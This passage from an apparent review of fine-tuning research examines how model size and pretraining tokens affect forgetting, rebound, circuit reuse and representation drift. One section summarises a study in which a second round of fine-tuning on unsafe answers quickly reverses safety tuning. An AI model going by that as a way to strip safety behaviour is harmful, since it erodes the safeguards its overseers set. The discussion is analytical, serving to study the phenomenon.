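| Forgetting, 1% pretraining text | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Loss on arXiv papers after fine-tuning | 2.13 | 1.84 |

The larger model forgets less even though it learns more of the new text. But it was also pretrained on eight times as many tokens. Bethune and colleagues aimed for 100 tokens per parameter in every model, and the actual ratios fall from about 124 in the smallest to 79 in the largest. They acknowledge that they did not explore other combinations of size and token count.

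Because N and D rise together, formulas that give them very different effects can fit the same measurements. If D is always 100N, multiplying the formula's main term by D^0.5 and dividing it by N^0.5 changes only the constant A. Here is how three such formulas for arXiv papers compare, leaving out E.

| Main term proportional to | Double parameters only | Double tokens only | Double both |
|---|---|---|---|
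| 1/N^0.74 | −40% | no change | −40% |
| D^0.5/N^1.24 | −58% | +41% | −40% |
| 1/(N^0.24 × D^0.5) | −15% | −29% | −40% |

Extra tokens make a model forget more under the second formula and less under the third. The second has the same form as the formula Kumar and colleagues fitted to the damage from rounding, and they did vary size and token count separately.

The learning rate also changed with size. Bethune's team fine-tuned every model at a thirtieth of its peak pretraining rate. That peak was 1 × 10⁻³ for the three smaller models and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the two larger ones. The larger models' lower fine-tuning rate may therefore explain part of the apparent benefit of size. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because a formula fitted only to the three smaller models, on datasets of up to 3 million tokens, predicted the larger models' pretraining losses with an average error of 0.83%. For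 a loss of 3, that is an error of about 0.025, which is small but not negligible compared with forgetting of 0.09.

For the 1.27-billion-parameter model, E makes up about two thirds of the predicted forgetting. Bethune and colleagues suggest that E depends little on the new text. Their fine-tuning learning rate was higher than the rate at the end of pretraining, and even training on pretraining data alone at that rate would undo some of the benefit of learning-rate decay. If they are right, a sufficiently large model would show almost the same forgetting whatever it learned, and a lower fine-tuning learning rate might remove much of that forgetting.

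An earlier law has a similar shape, but the parameters it counts are those trained during fine-tuning, not those of the whole model. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. Forgetting grew with the number of trainable weights and the number of fine-tuning steps. Kalajdzievski didn't vary the base model's size or its pretraining tokens, so the law can't show what a larger model would do.

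### Mixing in a little pretraining text

Replay, which mixes old data into new training, can reduce forgetting much as using a larger model does. In Bethune's formula, including 1% pretraining text multiplies the parameter count N by 1 + 544 × 0.01, or 6.4, for arXiv papers. The 109-million-parameter model then forgets roughly as much as a 700-million-parameter model would without replay.

The benefit of replay depends on the fine-tuning text. Under the fitted constants, 1% replay cuts the main term of forgetting to half for Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining text, and to about a twenty-eighth for a set of generated mathematics problems, which does not. Replay barely raised fine-tuning loss in the experiments. One run that reached its best point after about 1,800 steps needed only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text.

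Replay may also reduce the harm from long pretraining. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares ordinary instruction tuning with two alternatives: constant replay and a gradual change from the pretraining loss to the instruction loss. Models trained with either alternative still performed well on the target task and degraded less from overtraining. The degradation that Springer and colleagues measured therefore comes partly from switching abruptly to a narrow dataset.

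### Studies in which size does not help

Kalajdzievski cites Luo and colleagues (2023) as finding that larger models forget more during instruction tuning, the opposite of Bethune's result. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises their study in the same way. How they measured forgetting may explain some of the disagreement. In one of their examples, a model's score on the social-science part of MMLU dropped from 36.2% to 26.1%, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A smaller model that started at 28% could have dropped only 3 points, however badly fine-tuning damaged it, whereas pretraining loss has no limit on how far it can rise.

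*CapTrack* (2026) groups models from several families into small, medium and large. Smaller models forgot more of certain abilities, but for most abilities, forgetting had no steady relationship with size. Pooling families presumably mixes different pretraining datasets and token counts, which could hide a real effect of size or create a false one.

The fine-tuning recipe also affects how much a model forgets. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 still forgot catastrophically with some settings. With better settings, it gained about as much on the new task and forgot little or nothing. When two model sizes are fine-tuned with the same recipe, any difference between them may therefore only reflect how well the recipe suits each size.

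### How quickly further tuning undoes a behaviour

Forgetting usually means losing what a model learned in pretraining, but a model can also lose what it learned in fine-tuning. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a second round of fine-tuning reverses the first. They call a fast return towards pretrained behaviour "rebound", and tested separately whether it increases with parameters and with tokens.

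In one task, they first trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 1,000 to 10,000 positive reviews. They then trained it on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews and measured how many of its continuations were still positive. In the other task, they did the same with safe and unsafe answers to users, which a separate model scored for safety.

The size test used Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The token test used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. In both tests, the score fell faster at first in larger or longer-trained models and then levelled off more. Further tests with TinyLlama at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion tokens showed the same trend. The paper plots these scores but doesn't tabulate them, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

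Ji and colleagues don't report how many tokens the Qwen models were trained on. If the counts were similar, the larger models had fewer tokens per parameter and still rebounded more, whereas TinyLlama rebounded more as its tokens per parameter rose. In that case, the ratio alone couldn't explain both results. The TinyLlama checkpoints also come from one run, so the learning rate may have fallen between them.

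A simpler explanation for both trends is that better models learn the second dataset faster. Ji and colleagues also reversed the order on the film reviews, training first on negative text and then on positive, and larger models again changed faster, as one would expect if they learned whatever came last more quickly. A model that became more positive in the first round also had further to fall in the second. Fine-tuning on unrelated text instead of opposite text would be a better test, because the model could not then move towards its pretrained behaviour by imitating the new examples.

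The paper's results also let us compare sizes at an equal token count, although the team did not use them for this purpose. They saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier snapshots to imitate later ones (forwards) and later snapshots to imitate earlier ones (backwards). Going backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which they take as evidence that models resist fine-tuning. The loss was on average 0.024 lower going backwards for Llama-2-7B and 0.022 lower for Llama-2-13B. Meta trained both on 2 trillion tokens, so a larger size alone did not increase this resistance, at least between these two models.

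### The compression argument

Ji and colleagues explain rebound by treating a language model as a file compressor. If the model gives a token probability p, a compressor can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Lowering the prediction loss on a text is therefore the same as compressing it better.

They then consider one model that compresses three datasets together: D₁ from pretraining, a much smaller D₂ from the first round of fine-tuning, and D₃ from the second. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, l the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂, and γ₁ and γ₂ the normalised compression rates of the first two. Their theorem is that for large k and small l,

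dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "of the same order as". When a little of D₃ arrives, compression of the first fine-tuning data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. With 2 trillion pretraining tokens and 2 million fine-tuning tokens, k is a million. The authors compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

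The main weakness is that the theorem describes the best way to compress all three datasets at once, while real fine-tuning happens in sequence. Two thousand negative reviews would hardly affect a compressor that also had to store trillions of tokens, but they change a real model because the second round trains it on nothing else.

The theorem also does not predict the TinyLlama result. In Ji and colleagues' proof, when k is large, the change in γ₂ shrinks in proportion to 1/k and the change in γ₁ in proportion to 1/k². Ten times as much pretraining would therefore make the fine-tuned behaviour ten times more stable and the pretrained behaviour a hundred times more stable. The gap between them would widen, but the fine-tuned behaviour should still disappear more slowly with more pretraining, whereas in TinyLlama it disappeared faster.

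The theorem has no term for model size either. Its sign is also a problem, because the authors define the normalised rate as a constant minus the compressed length per token. A higher rate should therefore mean better compression, yet they interpret the rise in both rates as damage. They also acknowledge that it is a weakness to assume that probabilities in every dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few values are very large. The experiments on rebound may still be right, but they need a different explanation.

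### Returning to old behaviour while losing old abilities

Even if longer pretraining makes a model return more readily to its pretrained behaviour, the model does not necessarily forget less of its pretraining. Ji and colleagues score one feature of the output, such as its tone, while forgetting concerns everything the model learned in pretraining.

Suppose one weight controls tone and another affects general knowledge, and both start at 0. The first round of fine-tuning moves the tone weight to 0.2 and the knowledge weight to 0.1. The second round returns the tone weight to 0 but moves the knowledge weight further, to 0.2. The damage to knowledge roughly quadruples, because it grows with the square of the weight's distance from its starting value.

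A more sensitive model could show both effects, since the same fine-tuning step would change its tone and its knowledge more. Sensitivity alone would not explain why the score then levels off near the pretrained behaviour. Measuring the pretraining loss after each round, for every checkpoint and size, would show whether the models that rebound most also forget most.

### One and four billion parameters through every stage of training

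In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters on varying amounts of educational web text, up to 320 billion tokens. They gave each pretraining run its own complete learning-rate schedule.

Models with 1 and 4 billion parameters then went through three more stages of training. The first used another 50 billion tokens, 42 billion of mathematics and 8 billion of the earlier web text. The second used 100,000 worked solutions, and the third was reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Together, these stages change a model much more than ordinary instruction tuning does. For the 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 80 billion tokens, the first stage alone increased the number of training tokens by more than half.

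The table shows accuracy in percent when the model answers each question 16 times and only its most common answer is graded. The other subjects are code, logic, tables and common sense. Each pair gives the score after training on the solutions, then the score after reinforcement learning.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
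| 1 billion | 80 billion | 80 | 14.1 / 21.4 | 24.6 / 31.0 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 160 | 14.2 / 22.5 | 25.6 / 31.6 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 320 | 16.1 / 25.0 | 24.8 / 29.9 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 20 | 13.2 / 20.0 | 23.4 / 29.6 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 40 | 26.4 / 34.8 | 26.0 / 33.2 |

More pretraining helped the smaller model a lot at first. Its mathematics score after training on the solutions was only about 8% with 20 billion tokens. Doubling the tokens from 160 to 320 billion still raised the final mathematics score from 22.5% to 25.0%. Qi and colleagues describe the benefit beyond 80 billion tokens as negligible, including after reinforcement learning, which seems too strong for mathematics.

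On other subjects, the final score fell from 31.6% to 29.9% over the same doubling. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts also fell, from 64.9% to 62.6%. But when the model gave only one answer, its score barely changed, from 28.2% to 28.3%. Qi and colleagues see the declines as consistent with catastrophic overtraining. If that is the cause, the declines begin at a much lower ratio than in OLMo-1B, possibly because the later training was much longer. Chance could also explain a drop of 2 points, since there was apparently only one pretraining run per budget.

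The effect of size depends on the token count. When both models were trained on 160 billion tokens, the larger one was far ahead in mathematics. At 80 billion it was slightly behind, and it was also behind the smaller model trained on 320 billion tokens, which used the same pretraining compute. Qi and colleagues conclude that extra parameters help only once a model is trained on enough text. That may be right, but the larger model's score doubled between 80 and 160 billion tokens, which could also mean that something went wrong in the 80-billion-token run. Repeating that run would help to check.

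These results don't show whether larger models can take more tokens before they decline. The fully trained 4-billion-parameter models stop at 40 tokens per parameter, while the smaller model's scores on other subjects dropped only when pretraining went from 160 to 320 tokens per parameter. Before the later stages, the larger base model kept improving for slightly longer and levelled off by 320 billion tokens, or 80 per parameter. Reaching 320 per parameter would take 1.28 trillion tokens.

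*EvoLM* also tests whether a checkpoint from a longer run can stand in for a model trained on a complete schedule. It compares a model trained on a complete 40-billion-token schedule with a checkpoint taken 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run. Before fine-tuning, their average accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. After one pass through the solutions, the model from the complete schedule solved 18.0% of the easiest problems from MATH, a mathematics test, within 16 attempts, and the checkpoint solved 9.4%.

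Here, the model that had completed its learning rate decay did better after fine-tuning, whereas Yano and colleagues found the opposite. They chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model, which may explain part of the difference. If checkpoints taken before the decay is complete generally do worse after fine-tuning, the earlier OLMo-1B checkpoints were at a disadvantage, and comparing complete runs would have shown a larger decline.

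### Experiments that vary both

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran over 450 experiments in which they pretrained a model on D₁ tokens of web text and then trained it further on D₂ tokens, often of code or mathematics. They describe the loss on the second dataset with

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

More pretraining lowers the loss at the start of the second stage, but it also makes the loss fall more slowly with D₂. Under the formula, the two effects cancel when log D₂ = α₁/α₃. With invented values of 0.25 for α₁ and 0.01 for α₃, and natural logarithms, D₂ is 72 billion tokens at that point. Beyond it, the base model with less pretraining would end with the lower loss, if the formula still holds there. Instruction tuning normally uses far fewer tokens.

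Learning-rate decay doesn't seem to be the cause. When Liew and Kato started the second stage on code from checkpoints saved before decay, they still needed the α₃ term, and leaving it out raised the prediction error from 0.0014 to 0.0024. This agrees with the loss of plasticity that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found at a constant learning rate.

Liew and Kato also added parameters after pretraining by copying a model's layers to double its size. The more tokens the original model had seen, the less the enlarged model gained from further training, and this effect was stronger than the one they found for code. Adding parameters late is therefore a poor way to compensate for long pretraining, but this result provides little evidence about models that had those parameters from the start.

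The broadest set of such models that researchers have fine-tuned comes from Roberts and colleagues and covers 106 combinations of size and token count. They trained every model for six passes through the same task data at the same learning rate, but measured only success on the task. If they also tested the models on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning, they could fit separate exponents for N and D to forgetting, which isn't possible with Bethune's models.

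Qi and colleagues also cite a scaling study by Zhang and colleagues (2024), which found that increasing model size improved fine-tuning performance more than adding pretraining data did. This finding, too, is about learning. For damage to what a model already knew, the closest result that varies both parameters and pretraining tokens is still Kumar's rounding experiment. The table compares these studies with the ones on rounding and plasticity.

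| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | More parameters | More pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | Parameters and tokens together | About 100 tokens per parameter | Less forgetting, with more tokens | Not separated from size |
| Kalajdzievski | Trainable weights and steps in fine-tuning | The base model | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ji and colleagues, Qwen | Parameters | Fine-tuning data; token counts not reported | Faster reversal of tuned behaviour | Not tested |
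| Ji and colleagues, TinyLlama | Tokens | 1.1 billion parameters | Not tested | Faster reversal of tuned behaviour |
| Qi and colleagues | Parameters and tokens | Later training stages | Better scores at 160 billion tokens, not at 80 billion | Better mathematics; other subjects level or slightly worse |
| Liew and Kato | Tokens in both stages; parameters added later | Type of model | Smaller gain from late growth after long pretraining | Better start, slower improvement |
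| Roberts and colleagues | Parameters and tokens | Fine-tuning recipe and serving compute | Fewer tasks solved than by small overtrained models | More tasks solved |
| Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues | Parameters and tokens | Sequence of languages | Later loss of plasticity | Plasticity eventually falls |
| Kumar and colleagues | Parameters and tokens | Type of learning-rate schedule | Less damage from rounding | More damage from rounding |

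## What longer pretraining does to the mechanisms that fine-tuning uses

A few teams have examined the internals of language models to see whether fine-tuning reuses or breaks what pretraining built. Some found that fine-tuning works largely through components the base model already had. Others found that fine-tuning disturbs a model's internal representations more when it starts from a later pretraining checkpoint. Both findings can be right, though most of these studies did not vary the number of pretraining tokens.

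### How many directions fine-tuning needs

An early sign that pretraining prepares a model for fine-tuning came from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They wanted to know why a few thousand examples are enough to fine-tune a model with hundreds of millions of weights. Instead of letting every weight change freely, they trained only d numbers:

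θ = θ₀ + Pz

Fine-tuning can be restricted to d trainable numbers, each of which sets how far the weights move from their pretrained values along a fixed random direction. With d = 1, the weights can only move back and forth along one line, and each extra number adds another direction. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which restricted fine-tuning reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning, where every weight is free to change. For example, if full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the restricted version has to reach 76.5%.

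RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights, but training just 207 numbers was enough for it to learn MRPC, which involves judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

The team pretrained the smaller RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily on all six. Each step used about 1,000 texts of up to 512 tokens, so the run covered up to 100 billion tokens, or about 800 per parameter. RoBERTa learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so this ratio is only loosely comparable with those of later models.

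If longer pretraining leaves more for fine-tuning to reuse, intrinsic dimension should fall in this way. The required score also rose as the checkpoints improved, which makes the fall more impressive. But for most of the low-dimensional runs, the team reused learning rates tuned on fully trained models, which may have suited the later checkpoints better. The measure also can't identify which mechanisms fine-tuning used. Each random direction changes weights throughout the model, so fine-tuning on a task with a low intrinsic dimension can still disturb everything else the model has learned.

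Aghajanyan and colleagues compared model sizes separately, using released models from eight families. Larger models generally had a lower intrinsic dimension on MRPC, but the families differed in their pretraining methods and data. BERT-Base and BERT-Large are a closer comparison. On MRPC, BERT-Large had a lower intrinsic dimension than BERT-Base when fine-tuning could scale each layer separately (1,037 against 1,608), but a higher one when it could not (2,493 against 1,861). On QQP, a similar task with about 100 times as many examples, BERT-Large had a far lower intrinsic dimension either way.

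### Heads change while the algorithm stays

Later work tried to identify the mechanisms, which researchers call circuits. A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that reproduces most of the model's performance on a task by itself. To test a candidate circuit, researchers run the model on a normal input but replace the signals outside the circuit with those from a misleading input. If the model still answers correctly, the circuit is enough for the task.

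*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows the circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each Pythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens and has 154 saved checkpoints.

In the task they studied most closely, the model reads that John and Mary went to a shop and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to predict "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Another group lowers the probability of the repeated name.

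Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of every size. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head took on this role after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, but other heads took over and the model kept its ability. The team measured how much each step of the algorithm mattered at many checkpoints, in models from 160 million parameters up. After the circuit had formed, each step's importance stayed about the same, even when different heads performed it.

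For this task, the algorithm was in place within the first 3% of pretraining, and the rest of pretraining changed which heads carried it out. Extra pretraining can't make a mechanism that forms this early much more available to fine-tuning, but it might do so for the mechanisms behind harder tasks, which models this small can't solve. Tigges and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the models.

Circuits in the larger models generally kept more of the same components from one checkpoint to the next. This could be because the models are larger or because they saw fewer tokens per parameter, about 110 in the largest model compared with about 1,900 in the 160-million-parameter model. Only the smallest model markedly lost an ability. It got worse at matching verbs to their subjects towards the end of training, when it had seen about 4,300 tokens per parameter. It was also the weakest model, so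 this is at most a hint that overtraining was the cause.

### What fine-tuning adds to a circuit

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) report the clearest case of mechanism reuse in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of which object is where. The model reads a list of seven boxes and their contents, such as an apple in box F, then has to complete a sentence about what one of the boxes contains.

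In Llama-7B, the team found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the accuracy of the full model. The heads work in four groups that pass along the position of the requested box in the text, so that the last group can fetch the right object. The team then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads |
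|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored almost zero. Arithmetic training improved entity tracking by 0.16. The original heads alone improved by 0.06 or 0.07, and the rest of the gain depended on other components. When the team searched for circuits from scratch in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads in each, including roughly all of the original ones, so fine-tuning had both strengthened the old circuit and extended it.

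The team also copied activations, the numbers that components pass to one another, from a fine-tuned model's circuit into the base model, which then tracked entities better. This is stronger evidence than a list of shared heads because it means the base model could already use the improved signals. The two models must therefore represent the information in a similar way.

Prakash and colleagues started from one base checkpoint, Llama-7B, so their experiment can't show whether more pretraining makes reuse easier. Meta trained that model on 1 trillion tokens, about 150 per parameter, which is far below the ratio at which OLMo-1B declined. Prakash and colleagues also counted every MLP block, the part of each layer that processes one position at a time, as part of the computation, so changes inside those blocks would not appear in the circuit.

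*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) follows Pythia-1.4B through fine-tuning on five mathematical tasks and looks for a new circuit at each of ten checkpoints. On most tasks, the circuits reproduced over 80% of the model's performance both before and during fine-tuning. The connections between components changed more than the components themselves, so comparing only the components could miss much of the change. Fine-tuning may therefore keep most of a mechanism's components but connect them differently, which is a weaker form of reuse than strengthening a circuit that already works.

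### Shared components are weak evidence

A circuit found before fine-tuning might also reappear afterwards because almost every task needs the same components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic, tracking names and answering science questions. They switched off one task's circuit and compared the damage with that from switching off the other five tasks' circuits.

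When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

Circuits of individual neurons inside the MLP blocks were much more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but they varied from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for an example also mattered for at least half of the other examples of that task. Neurons therefore give a more specific description of a task than components do, but a less stable one.

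Li and Subramani's result weakens any argument for reuse based on overlap between large components. It's less of a problem for Prakash's experiment, which identified a role for each group of heads and moved signals between models. Still, the circuit for an unrelated task would be a better control than random heads, which are easy to beat.

The circuit found for a task also depends on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani used two methods, and the resulting circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit. Circuits that the first method found for different tasks overlapped more, by 56%. A comparison of models before and after fine-tuning therefore has to use the same method on both, and circuits from different papers can't safely be compared.

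The two researchers also followed OLMo-2-1B through pretraining. The components that mattered for a task were most consistent across examples within the first 32 billion tokens, and became less consistent over the rest of the run. This could mean that the model developed more specialised ways of handling different examples, or that its circuits became more diffuse. Switching off the circuits didn't help decide between these explanations, because the model's accuracy on the tasks was close to chance for most of training.

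### The angle between two sets of representations

Rofin and colleagues measured damage more directly, by comparing a model's internal representations before and after fine-tuning. They took the activations at a given layer and found the k directions along which those of the base model varied most, then did the same for the fine-tuned model. Each set of directions spans a flat space, and the measure is the average angle between the two spaces:

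mean principal angle = (1/k) Σᵢ arccos σᵢ(Q_base Q_FTᵀ)

The rows of Q_base and Q_FT are the two sets of directions, and the ith singular value of their product, σᵢ, is the cosine of the ith angle. For example, if k is 2, the base model's activations lie in a plane. If fine-tuning tilts that plane by 30 degrees around a line in it, the old and new planes still share the line, so the angles are 0 and 30 degrees, and their average is 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians. Identical models have an average angle of zero.

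In the fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B checkpoints, the angle stayed level over the roughly 10 trillion tokens of pretraining at a constant learning rate. It rose sharply when the learning rate began to decay, along with sharpness and forgetting. So if longer pretraining alone made representations easier to disturb, the effect was too small to see in this model.

The surge in angles may partly reflect faster learning, since each checkpoint got the same number of fine-tuning steps and the later ones may have fitted the instruction data better. The team did compare angles at equal training loss when they fine-tuned a single base model at several learning rates, and higher rates still gave larger angles. Repeating that comparison for checkpoints from before and after the decay would show how much of the surge remains at equal loss.

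A rotation of the main directions might also have little to do with the features that a model uses. To check this, Rofin's team used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a much longer list of features, only a few of them active at a time. People can often name what a feature represents, such as text about a certain city. The team used autoencoders that Google DeepMind had published for Gemma 3, with about 16,000 features each, at four layers of the 1-billion-parameter model. During fine-tuning, the distance between the feature lists of the base and fine-tuned models rose almost exactly in step with the angle.

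The agreement between the two measures supports using the angle to measure feature drift. It isn't evidence about pretraining length, because all the fine-tuning started from the same Gemma model. It also can't show that the drift harmed anything, because both measures depend on the same activations.

An experiment by Rofin and colleagues on a small artificial network suggests what the drift might do. They pretrained the network on one set of features, then fine-tuned it on a partly overlapping set with too few examples to determine every weight. With small steps, the network learned the new task while staying closer to its pretrained features, whereas large steps made it lose more of the features that the new task didn't need. Springer and colleagues analysed a linear network in which fine-tuning instead damaged the features it reused. Both kinds of damage could occur in a language model.

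### Damaged or bypassed?

Neither the angle nor the loss can show whether fine-tuning has damaged a mechanism or only bypassed it. A bypassed mechanism still works, but something else now determines the output.

In an invented example, a model has to choose between two names. It adds up the scores that its components give the right name relative to the wrong one, then turns the total into a probability. One attention head contributes most of the total.

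| | Before fine-tuning | Head damaged | Head bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the head | +2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Score from the rest of the base model | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Score from a new component | – | – | −2.0 |
| Total | +1.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Probability of the right name | 80% | 35% | 35% |
| Loss | 0.22 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The last two columns have the same loss and the same perplexity, about 2.8, so an experimenter who measured only these would describe both cases as forgetting.

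The angle doesn't help either, because it can be large when nothing is broken. Suppose the base model's activations vary along three directions, with variances of 5, 3 and 1, and the measure compares the top two directions before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adds a new direction for conversational style, with a variance of 4. The top two are now the first direction and the new one, so the old second direction drops out of the comparison, even though it is unchanged and the rest of the model can still read it. The angles are 0 and 90 degrees, averaging 45 degrees.

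The angle can also be zero when a mechanism is broken. If a model stores "John" along one direction and "Mary" along another, and fine-tuning swaps the two, they still span the same space, so the angle is zero. But any later component that hasn't adjusted to the swap will read the wrong name.

Prakash's method of copying activations between models could show whether fine-tuning damaged the head or bypassed it. In the table, copying the head's activation from the base model into the fine-tuned one would bring the probability back to 80% if the head was damaged. It would change nothing if the head was bypassed, because the head already gives the right signal. Switching off the new component would restore the probability if the head was bypassed and change nothing if it was damaged. The results would be less clear in real models, where other heads may take over from a damaged one, as they did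 during Pythia's pretraining.

A little further training might restore a bypassed mechanism, but the model would have to relearn a damaged one. Prakash and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning small purpose-built transformers rarely alters the capabilities they learned in pretraining. If this also holds for language models, some of the forgetting in the overtraining experiments may come from mechanisms being bypassed rather than damaged. Springer's noise tests are harder to explain this way, because random noise doesn't teach the model anything that could replace the original mechanism.

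### Quiet units and idle attention

If long training leaves parts of a network unused, fine-tuning might still be able to reuse old mechanisms but have less to build new ones with. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring three properties of the models they trained on eight languages in rotation. Earlier work had linked two of these properties, large weights and inactive units, to lost plasticity.

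The simplest was the average size of the weights. Larger weights may slow learning in networks like these, which rescale their activations at each layer.

The second was the share of dormant units in the MLP blocks. A unit counts as dormant if its average activity is at most 1% of the average for its layer. In the 53M model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant, so fewer than 5% of the units produced at least 99% of that layer's activity. In the 106M model, nearly 80% of the units in one layer became dormant. Because dormancy is measured relative to the layer's average, the dormant units may have become less active or the others may have become much more active.

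The third was how widely each attention head spreads its attention, measured by its entropy:

entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of attention on position i in the text. A head that attends to only one position has an entropy of zero, and one that attends equally to 1,000 positions has an entropy of 6.9. The team called a head collapsed if its average entropy was below 10% of the maximum, and lazy if it was above 90%. A lazy head blends nearly everything in the text, so its output contains little information about any particular word.

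None of these properties changed in step with the loss of plasticity.

| Property | Where it fits | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | Tended to rise with training | Fell in the 106M model for 12 cycles after learning began to get worse; rose in the 53M model while learning was still improving |
| Dormant units | Rose in the 53M and 106M models | Did not rise in the 12M model after cycle 5, though its learning kept getting worse |
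| Collapsed heads | Rose in the 53M model | Fell in the 106M model |
| Lazy heads | Rose in the 106M model before learning got worse | Rose in the 12M model only afterwards |

The entire first layer of the 12M model increasingly collapsed, and an entire layer of the 53M model collapsed for several cycles and then recovered.

Several causes could contribute, with a different one mattering most at each size. That would explain why no single property fits all the models, but it would also explain almost any other pattern of results. Resetting the dormant units and then repeating the Vietnamese test, for example, would be more informative than further correlations. The team made these measurements only in models whose training language kept changing, so it's unclear whether the same happens in ordinary pretraining.

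### A mechanism can be reusable without being robust

The evidence for reuse and the evidence for damage concern different properties. A mechanism is reusable if fine-tuning can get new behaviour from it with a small change, and robust if it keeps working when the weights change for other reasons. Prakash's experiment tests reuse by showing that a circuit still contributed after successful fine-tuning. Rofin's angles are relevant to robustness because they measure how far fine-tuning moves the representations, whether or not the task required it.

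The same property can make a mechanism both easy to reuse and easy to break. Suppose a mechanism multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and pretraining requires their product to be 1. Two versions of this mechanism meet that requirement equally well.

| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for an input of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortest move that doubles the output | 0.59 | 0.10 |
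| Output after adding 0.05 to both weights | 1.10 | 1.51 |

Both versions are complete, and a test of the base model would not distinguish them. If a new task needs twice the output, the weights in the second version have to move only about a sixth as far as those in the first. But if fine-tuning on something else shifts both weights by 0.05, the second version's output is off by 51%, compared with 10% for the first.

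This example also shows how learning-rate decay could matter. If the loss is half the squared error, the steepest curvature is a² + b², which is 2 for the first version and about 100 for the second. Gradient descent can settle at the first version with any learning rate below 1, but at the second, more fragile version only with a rate below 0.02. Training that starts at a higher rate could therefore settle at the fragile version only after the rate decays. It is an open question whether real attention heads become lopsided in this way.

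The timing also fits this account. The circuit for tracking names formed within 8 billion tokens, while SmolLM3's representations became easier to disturb only after about 10 trillion. The mechanism for a simple ability may therefore form long before further pretraining starts to make it fragile. However, these results come from different models and tasks, and the intrinsic dimension of the RoBERTa tasks was still falling when that pretraining run ended.

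### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to fine-tune checkpoints that differ only in token count and compare their circuits before and after, though the literature on circuits is large and may contain one. Each of the studies above did only part of this. Tigges and colleagues varied the token count without fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues fine-tuned, but from a single base checkpoint. Rofin's team varied the token count and fine-tuned, but measured the drift of whole layers without identifying any mechanism in them.

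This is hard to study partly because few models have public checkpoints, and not all of those are suitable. Sun and Dredze chose OLMo-1B for *Amuro and Char* partly because the other model they tried, RedPajama-INCITE, improved only slightly with fine-tuning.

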